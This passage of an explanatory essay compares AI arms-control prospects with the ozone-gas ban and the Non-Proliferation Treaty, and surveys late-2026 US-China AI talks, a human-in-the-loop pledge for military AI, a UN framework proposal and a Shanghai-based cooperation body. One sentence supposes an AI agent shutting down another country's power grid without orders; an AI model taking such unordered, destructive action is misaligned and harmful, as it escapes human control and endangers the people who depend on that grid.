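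Producers who broke the ban couldn't hide it for long. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. The scientists could detect the emissions without getting permission to enter a factory, because the gas had drifted to their measuring stations.

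AI has something in common with each of these cases. Governments could restrict trade in chips as they restricted trade in the gases, and a large data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory. But a country could hope to gain far more by secretly breaking an AI agreement than by secretly making the gases, which offered only cheap foam and refrigerators. No harmless substitute yet does everything powerful AI might do, though better safety research could help to supply one. If a company could make a controllable system that was nearly as capable and no more expensive, it would lose little by giving up the dangerous kind and might lobby for a ban on it, as DuPont did with the gases.

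### International AI agreements in late 2026

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build, but governments have been talking more. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese text calls it AI. In November Bessent said the talks had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

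The channel could be useful if, for example, one country's AI agent shut down part of the other's power grid without being ordered to. Like the nuclear hotline, it deals with misunderstandings and leaves both sides free to keep building. Analysts told ABC News that the two countries shared a risk but would go on competing (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

On 20 November, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Such a promise is easy to make, because no president wants a machine to start a war without asking. It is much harder to check, because a foreign inspector can't tell from looking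 at a weapon whether its software waits for an order. Even when a human is involved, a tired officer who has twenty seconds to approve a target may add very little judgement.

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China. The Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls only days before. So the two governments have agreed on something that takes no power away from either, while they continue to compete over the technology. According to a study Hatz describes, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw that they would gain by stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. According to the same study, no comparable agreement on AI can be expected until the major powers share some idea of what a stable situation would look like.

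The United Nations is trying to move faster on AI. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that governments could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet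 the deadline.

Many poorer countries want access to AI at least as much as they want protection from it. At the Barbados summit, participants asked for shared pools of computing power and an effort to keep the most advanced models under human control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty linked access to peaceful nuclear technology with protection from nuclear weapons, whereas the summit's final document made a nonbinding call for governments and companies to invest more in AI in poorer countries.

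Meanwhile, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in July to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China designed and hosts in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aims as international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. These aims don't include inspections or limits on dangerous systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency also began with broad aims and little power to inspect, but the United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members.

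Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs are the main issue left over from Shenzhen.
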